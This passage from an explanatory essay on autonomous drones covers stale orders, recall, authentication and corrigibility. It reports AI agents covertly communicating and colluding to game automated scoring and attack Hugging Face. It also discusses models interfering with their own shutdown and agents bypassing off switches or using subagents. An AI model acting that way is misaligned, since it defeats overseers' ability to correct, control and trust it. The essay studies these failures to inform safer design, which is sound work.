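For the four drones, prearranged areas are the best starting point because they require no messages. Drones that can reach each other could help with one another's work by claiming tasks for a limited time. No vote or elected leader should be able to unlock weapons, because if the group is divided, each half might separately decide to fire.

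### Errors that several drones share

Voting among drones corrects fewer mistakes when the drones tend to make the same ones. If three drones each mistake a lorry for a launcher 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong 2.8 percent of the time. But if they run the same model and have similar views of the target, they may all be wrong together, and the vote is then wrong 10 percent of the time. If half of each drone's errors come from a shared cause, such as netting that confuses the model, the majority is wrong about 5.8 percent of the time, so voting removes less than half of the errors.

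Different models or sensors would make the drones' errors more independent. A heat camera, for example, might show that the supposed launcher has a cold engine. But mixed equipment is harder to maintain, and drones with different models may predict one another's actions less accurately.

One drone's mistake can also spread through the group and return as apparent confirmation. Suppose drone 2 starts at even odds and, after one sighting, is 60 percent sure that it has seen a launcher. It tells drone 3, which tells drone 4, and both then report a launcher to drone 2. If drone 2 counts these as two new sightings, its odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, and its confidence rises to 77 percent, even though all the evidence came from one camera. Each report should therefore carry the time of the sighting and the number of the drone that made it, so that every drone counts it only once.

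### Joint aims nobody assigned

A group can also develop an aim that its controller never gave it. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposedly isolated, on a test of hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated their behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

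Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. They began working together on ways to fool the automatic scoring, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as a sprawling hierarchy. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

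The agents also shared the apparently mistaken belief that the scoring system would check how they had reached their answers, and much of their joint work was an attempt to get around this check. An early agent passed the belief on in notes to the one that became the main coordinator. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that most of the activity came from copies of a single internal model. This may have made the other agents more likely to accept the mistake.

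The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to analyse the records, so some details and estimates may be wrong. But the messages leave little doubt that the agents acted together.

Little of this applies directly to the drones in use today. The agents were capable language models with several days to work and a score to pursue. A cheap drone has a recognition network that can't devise a plan or explain one to another drone, and its battery may last less than an hour. The risk will be greater for large machines that carry language models and exchange messages in ordinary language, especially if they stay out of contact for days.

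The finding does give engineers good reason to test separation before relying on it as a safeguard. OpenAI's agents turned a shared software store into a message board, although it wasn't meant for that. Cooperating drones already have a channel. Engineers could limit it to fixed fields, such as position, time and type of target, and have ordinary code reject anything else. That would make it much harder for the drones to agree on a new plan, including a useful one.

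### Whether a group can be an agent

Rules that are sensible for each drone can together produce a bad result that no drone planned. Suppose three drones must each keep the launcher in view, stay 300 metres away from it and keep well apart from one another. They may end up on three sides of it, and the driver may flee through the gap into the village.

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit argues that AI safety lacks a mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents, such as companies and states. He says the theory should describe a group and its members as the same kind of object, so that it works at every level. It should also cover real situations, such as a group gaining power at its members' expense, and represent beliefs and goals as well as actions. He hopes such a theory would do for these groups what game theory did for conflict and cooperation.

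A reader replies that the key question is surely still whether the agent at the top is aligned. This is largely right while the links work, because an aligned controller that sees the drones surrounding the launcher can order one away. Kulveit answers that the higher level need not be the more powerful one. A university's tea appreciation society, for example, has only a little agency of its own. A lost link strengthens his answer, because the controller still influences the drones through its earlier orders but can't correct what they do together. The reader also doubts that one formal theory will be enough, since people who study economies and nations combine many partial ones. That doubt is reasonable, and Kulveit admits he has no satisfactory account of what makes a group an agent.

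In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) represent an agent as a set of probabilities for different outcomes, and combine several agents into one that is represented the same way. They prove that a combination can benefit every member only if there are at least three possible outcomes.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a more practical test, which treats a group as an agent if its behavior can be predicted by assuming that it rationally pursues a goal. A policy in training and its critic pass this test together. The critic is trained only to predict rewards, and the policy only to score well with the critic, but the pair behaves like one agent seeking rewards.

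Engineers could apply the same idea to the three drones by moving the village in a simulator. If the drones change their positions so that the launcher still ends up in the village, they are acting as if their goal is to drive it there. If the launcher flees into an empty field instead, the earlier result was a side effect of the spacing rules. Either way, the engineers would need to change the rules, and they would find the problem only by testing the drones as a group.

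## Expiry, recall and orders that arrive late

A drone that passes every test, alone and in a group, can still do harm by carrying out an order its controller has cancelled. A stale order is one that was right when given but no longer fits the situation or the sender's wishes. Two of the best-known cases involve people who kept fighting after their wars had ended.

### Onoda and the Shenandoah

In December 1944 the Japanese army sent Second Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda to the Philippine island of Lubang to destroy its airstrip and pier and to lead guerrilla fighting. His orders forbade him to surrender or take his own life. He and three other soldiers were hiding in the mountains when the war ended in 1945. They soon saw a leaflet announcing the peace, and a few months later aircraft dropped a surrender order from their general, Tomoyuki Yamashita. The men studied it and decided it was a forgery.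 In 1952 they dismissed letters and photographs from their families as a trick.

By 1974 one of the others had surrendered, soldiers and police had killed the other two, and Onoda was still fighting. A Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, found him that February but couldn't persuade him to stop. Onoda wanted an order from Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, who had given him his last instructions. The Japanese government found Taniguchi, by then a bookseller. He flew to Lubang and on 9 March ordered Onoda to cease military activity. Onoda surrendered the next day.

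Onoda may have known for years that the war was over. He had newspapers and a transistor radio, and the ghostwriter of his memoir later said that he knew. If so, the missing order was an excuse. A subordinate who decides which messages are genuine can prolong a mission indefinitely, and Onoda and his men allegedly killed up to 30 islanders.

The *Shenandoah* was a Confederate warship with orders to destroy the New England whaling fleet. Robert E. Lee surrendered the Confederacy's main army on 9 April 1865. The ship captured 38 vessels, and the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources (2016) dates 25 of those captures to between 27 May and 28 June. The captured whalers brought reports of the surrender, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Confederate Raider Fired the Final Shots of the Civil War*. The ship's second-in-command, William Whittle, accepted that several cities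 had fallen but did not believe that Lee had surrendered his whole army. Captain James Waddell trusted an April proclamation by the Confederate president that promised to continue the struggle. A letter of 19 June from James Bulloch, the agent who had sent the ship out, had not yet arrived.

Waddell did not stop raiding until 2 August, when one of his officers boarded a British ship, the *Barracouta*, and came back half an hour later with word that the war was over, according to Klein (2015). Waddell then disarmed his ship and sailed for Liverpool. He received what he called "official intelligence" of the war's end only on 6 November, from a British naval officer in Liverpool, according to Emerging Civil War's *Captain James Waddell of CSS Shenandoah* (2025).

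Onoda waited to hear from the right person, whereas Waddell believed the news once it came from a source with no reason to lie. The whalers had an obvious reason to lie, since a false report of peace might have saved their ships. Waddell also knew how easy deception was, because he flew British and American flags to get close to his victims.

### Limits that work without a message

An order can be given an expiry time before the unit leaves. The *Treaty of Peace and Amity* (GovInfo), which ended the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States, set similar time limits for the two navies. Under Article 2, each side had to return any ship it captured more than 12 days after ratification off most of the North American coast. The limit was 30 days in the rest of the North Atlantic, 60 days in the South Atlantic and 120 days in the most distant waters, which news took longest to reach.

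No such treaty ended the American Civil War. If the 120 days had run from Lee's surrender, the *Shenandoah*'s authority would have expired on 7 August, five days after it got the news from the *Barracouta*. The allowance was therefore a good estimate of how long news took to arrive, but it would have excused every capture the ship made in June. A drone's time limit should depend on how quickly its order is likely to become outdated, even if the outage may last much longer.

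The Pentagon's directive requires limits on time and area, and an enemy who controls the link can attack both. The enemy can jam a drone until its time runs out. Many drones also set their clocks by satellite navigation signals, so a forged signal that put the clock back an hour could give a drone an extra hour of authority. A drone can avoid this by counting the minutes from take-off on an onboard clock. Even a cheap quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by less than two seconds a day.

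An area limit depends on the drone's estimate of its position. A forged navigation signal that shifted the estimate by 600 metres could make the villagers' track appear to be inside the forest. If the enemy only jams the signal, the software can keep the drone farther inside the boundary as its position becomes less certain. With a possible error of 200 metres, a square 1 km wide shrinks to one 600 metres wide, which has 36 percent of the original area.

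Treaties require some munitions to make themselves harmless after a set time. A 1907 Hague convention permits unanchored contact mines only if they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires at least 90 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup, such as a battery that runs down, must leave no more than 1 in 1,000 working after 120 days. Of 5,000 mines, up to 500 could therefore still be live after 30 days and five after 120 days.

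A drone's fuse could similarly depend on a small battery that lasts 40 minutes. An enemy can't recharge it by radio, which makes it harder to defeat than a software limit. But the enemy can still delay the drone until the battery is flat, and somebody has to clear the explosive afterwards.

### Renewal and recall

Authority can also lapse unless the controller keeps renewing it. A lost-link timer restarts whenever the radio works, but the controller should send a renewal only after checking that the order still makes sense. If the controller sends a renewal every minute and each lasts ten minutes, the drone can act on a cancelled order for at most ten minutes. Random interference will rarely block ten renewals in a row, but an enemy with a jammer can block them and end the drone's authority at will.

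Recall has the opposite weakness, because the drone continues until a message stops it. Jamming therefore prolongs the mission, while a forged message ends it. German speakers working for the Royal Air Force began impersonating German air controllers on the radio during a raid on Kassel on the night of 22 October 1943. They countermanded real orders and sent night fighters to the wrong places or told them to land. When the Luftwaffe replaced its male controllers with women, the British put German-speaking women on the air.

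Cryptography provides a better test than a voice. The controller uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the text of each message, then attaches it. The drone carries a matching public key that can check signatures but not create them, so an enemy who captures the drone can't sign a recall. Each message also has a number, and the drone rejects any number it has already passed, so the enemy can't record an old message and reuse it.

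An enemy might also record a message near the transmitter while jamming the drone's reception, then transmit the recording later. Suppose that at 14:00 the controller sends permission to attack a convoy, and the drone never receives it. At 14:20 refugees are on the same road, and the enemy transmits the recording. The signature is genuine and the drone has not seen the message's number before, so only an expiry time in the message will stop the drone from accepting it. A late order to stop is usually still worth obeying, so a recall can remain valid for much longer than a permission.

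None of this gets a recall through jamming, and strict checks can also block a genuine recall. If Taniguchi had died before 1974, nobody could have met Onoda's condition. Giving a second person a key would solve that problem, but it would also give an enemy another key to steal.

A drone could require more proof that an order is genuine when obeying a forged one would do more harm. If its weapons lock whenever the link is down, a jammer can already disarm it, so a forged order to lock them gains the enemy little, and the drone can accept such an order on weak evidence. An order to land should need a valid signature, because a forged one could hand the drone to the enemy, and an order to unlock weapons should need the strongest proof.

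### Corrigibility and subagents

These mechanisms assume the drone will obey a genuine recall. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. They set four conditions. The system must tolerate correction, and preferably help with it. It must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, so it may create new agents only if those are corrigible too.

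A simple drone stops because its code makes it stop. Soares and colleagues write about systems capable enough to consider disabling such code. Almost any goal gives these systems a reason to avoid shutdown, because they can achieve more of the goal if they keep running.

One remedy they examine, called utility indifference, compensates the system for being shut down. Let U_N be its score for doing its normal task and U_S its score for shutting down properly. If somebody presses the shutdown button, the system receives U_S plus an adjustment f:

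f = E[U_N, if nobody presses] − E[U_S, if somebody presses]

E is the expected value. The adjustment makes the two outcomes equally good for the system, so it won't sacrifice anything to prevent a press, but it also won't sacrifice anything to keep its helpers stoppable. For example, a large drone can launch small relay drones with or without receivers for stop messages, and leaving the receivers out saves a little weight.

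| Relay drones | Score without a shutdown | Score after a shutdown | Adjustment | Adjusted score after a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With receivers | 9 | 0 | +9 | 9 |
| Without receivers | 10 | −100 | +110 | 10 |

The large drone prefers relays without receivers in both cases, because the adjustment cancels the penalty of 100. Soares and colleagues, who used the example of heavy machinery on a building site, proved that this happens no matter how small the saving or how great the harm. They concluded that no existing proposal met all their conditions for shutdown.

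Later designs try to fill the gap. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that has a reason to pass its shutdown behaviour on to its successors, if several conditions hold and its builders take some physical precautions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks deference to people first and the task last, so no gain on the task can outweigh deference. The strict ranking in the order for the four drones follows the same principle.

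Stuart Armstrong argues in *The subagent problem is really hard* that turning off an AI achieves little once other agents are carrying on its task. A central controller creates this situation every time it sends out drones. If operators discover that the controller has gone wrong and switch it off, drones that have lost their links will continue with its last orders. The operators therefore need their own keys and transmitters to recall the drones without the controller's help.

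An AI can also use subagents to get around other limits. *Tackling the subagent problem* gives the example of an AI that is forbidden to leave a certain space but sends something else out instead. A drone confined to the forest could ask another drone to pursue the launcher. A ban on subagents would have to define them, and Armstrong doubts that anyone has a good definition, since even a company or an employee might count.

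Armstrong suggests measuring agency by how much a helper uses information that arrives after it sets off. In his example, a robot has to find a paperclip behind one of a hundred doors, and an announcement reveals the right door after the robot's owner has gone to sleep. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds 1 percent of the time, and one that acts on the announcement always succeeds. By this measure an artillery shell in flight is hardly an agent, while a drone searching for a launcher clearly is. Armstrong expects the definition to fail without some further idea, but it separates the weapons for which recall matters most from the rest.

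Engineers would have to test a drone's response to a recall separately, because a drone usually carries a smaller, compressed model instead of an exact copy of the AI directing it. The reply that an AI's easiest way to make a helper is to copy itself, and that an exact copy of a corrigible system is also corrigible, doesn't cover this case.

### Why a well-meaning machine might ignore a recall

A machine might also leave its off switch alone because it expects people to use the switch well. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot whose goal is to benefit a person but which is unsure what would do so. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to stop it. If the action has an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20, acting immediately is worth 4 on average. A rational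 person would stop the action only if it were harmful, so proposing it first is worth 8 on average.

The robot gains less from waiting for a person's decision when it is more certain whether its action is good, or when the person makes more mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for a driverless car to offer a toddler an off switch. Being switched off also tells the robot about its plan only if the person's choice depends on whether the action is good, so the robot learns nothing about the plan if lightning hits the switch.

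Forged recalls can lead a drone to ignore genuine ones. Suppose a drone loses 20 points by continuing after a genuine recall and gains 10 by ignoring a forged one. If it can't tell them apart and maximizes its expected score, it should obey as long as more than one recall in three is genuine. If an enemy sends three forgeries for every genuine recall, continuing gains 2.5 points on average, so the drone ignores them all. Authentication therefore preserves the drone's reason to obey genuine recalls, as well as protecting its mission from forged ones.

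The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, an assistant has code that may delete some files for a person. Only the person knows which operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

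| Operating system | Running old code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, a person with version 1.0 expects an average of −1 and refuses, while a person with version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees. The average result is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best plan therefore bypasses the off switch half the time, even though the person and the assistant want the same thing.

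If the assistant could report which code it had, the person would approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. A link that carries the machine's full observation removes the problem, but a limited link may not. Garber and colleagues show that adding one possible message can turn an assistant that always defers into one that almost never does.

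Jamming could put a drone in this position by blocking its reports but not a recall order. A drone watching a launcher prepare to fire might calculate that its controller would let it stay if they knew about the launcher. But the controller may have recalled it because friendly artillery is about to hit the track.

The drone should still obey, even though obeying will sometimes be wrong. Garber and colleagues assume that the machine has exactly the same goals as the person, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the original result also requires an AI that already pursues what the person wants. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a machine with a wrong model of people's wishes may disobey a shutdown command. During an outage, a controller can't tell a drone that ignores a recall for a good reason from one that has the wrong goal. In tests of robots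 driven by language models, some models have interfered with their own shutdown.

Ordinary code outside the drone's model should therefore carry out a valid recall. The best shutdown behaviour may still depend on the situation, so *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to circumstances. If the drone is above a village, a recall should lock its weapons and send it to the collection point, because cutting the engine could kill someone.

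### When the link returns

After an outage, the controller may have a queue of unsent orders. If it sends them in sequence, a drone could start carrying out one that a later message cancels. The controller should discard the queue, read the drone's report and send one current order. Until that order arrives, the drone should continue its default action with its weapons locked. The Reaper crash in Japan showed the danger of handing back control the moment a signal returns.

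The two sides then have to combine their records. Here is how the launcher search might look if drone 2 regained contact at minute 20.

| Minute | Drone 2's record | Controller's record |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Last message from the controller | Last message from the drone |
| 14 | Launcher on the track with people beside it; starts to follow | No contact |
| 16 | Stops following and flies back to report | Another source reports villagers on the track |
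| 18 | Still flying back | Cancels the search and sends a recall; no acknowledgement |
| 20 | Sends its report and receives the recall | Receives the report |

The clocks have to agree, or the drone may appear to have followed the launcher after the recall. Investigators can line up the two records using the messages exchanged just before the link broke, which appear in both. The drone can also add to each log entry a short code computed from the previous entry, which makes later changes easy to detect but doesn't prove that an entry was true when it was written.

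Investigators should judge the drone's decision at minute 14 by the order it had and what it could observe at the time. It had no report of villagers until the link returned. Following the launcher arguably broke the wording of the order but served its purpose. The drone also acted on a cancelled order for two minutes, but this was not disobedience because the recall had not arrived. The investigation would be much more serious if the log showed that the drone had received a valid recall at minute 18 and carried on.

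People who acted on stale orders have often escaped punishment. The *Shenandoah*'s crew feared hanging as pirates, but the British government let them go. Britain later paid the United States $15.5 million in damages for enabling Confederate raiders. President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines pardoned Onoda, but in 1996 a town council on Lubang asked Onoda to compensate the families of seven people he had allegedly killed.

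When a drone causes harm, investigators have to trace it to people's decisions. A planner who set a two-hour limit on an order likely to be out of date in 15 minutes is responsible for that choice. If the drone ignored a valid recall, its developers and the officials who approved it have to explain why. The commander is responsible for harm that the order allowed.

Sometimes a drone will kill a family because its recall was jammed, even though everyone acted reasonably. The 1814 treaty required the return of ships captured after the deadline, whether or not their captors had heard of the peace. Governments could adopt a similar rule for drones, requiring a force to compensate the victims of anything its drone does after the order is cancelled, without anyone having to prove fault. Commanders would then have a financial reason to keep time limits short.
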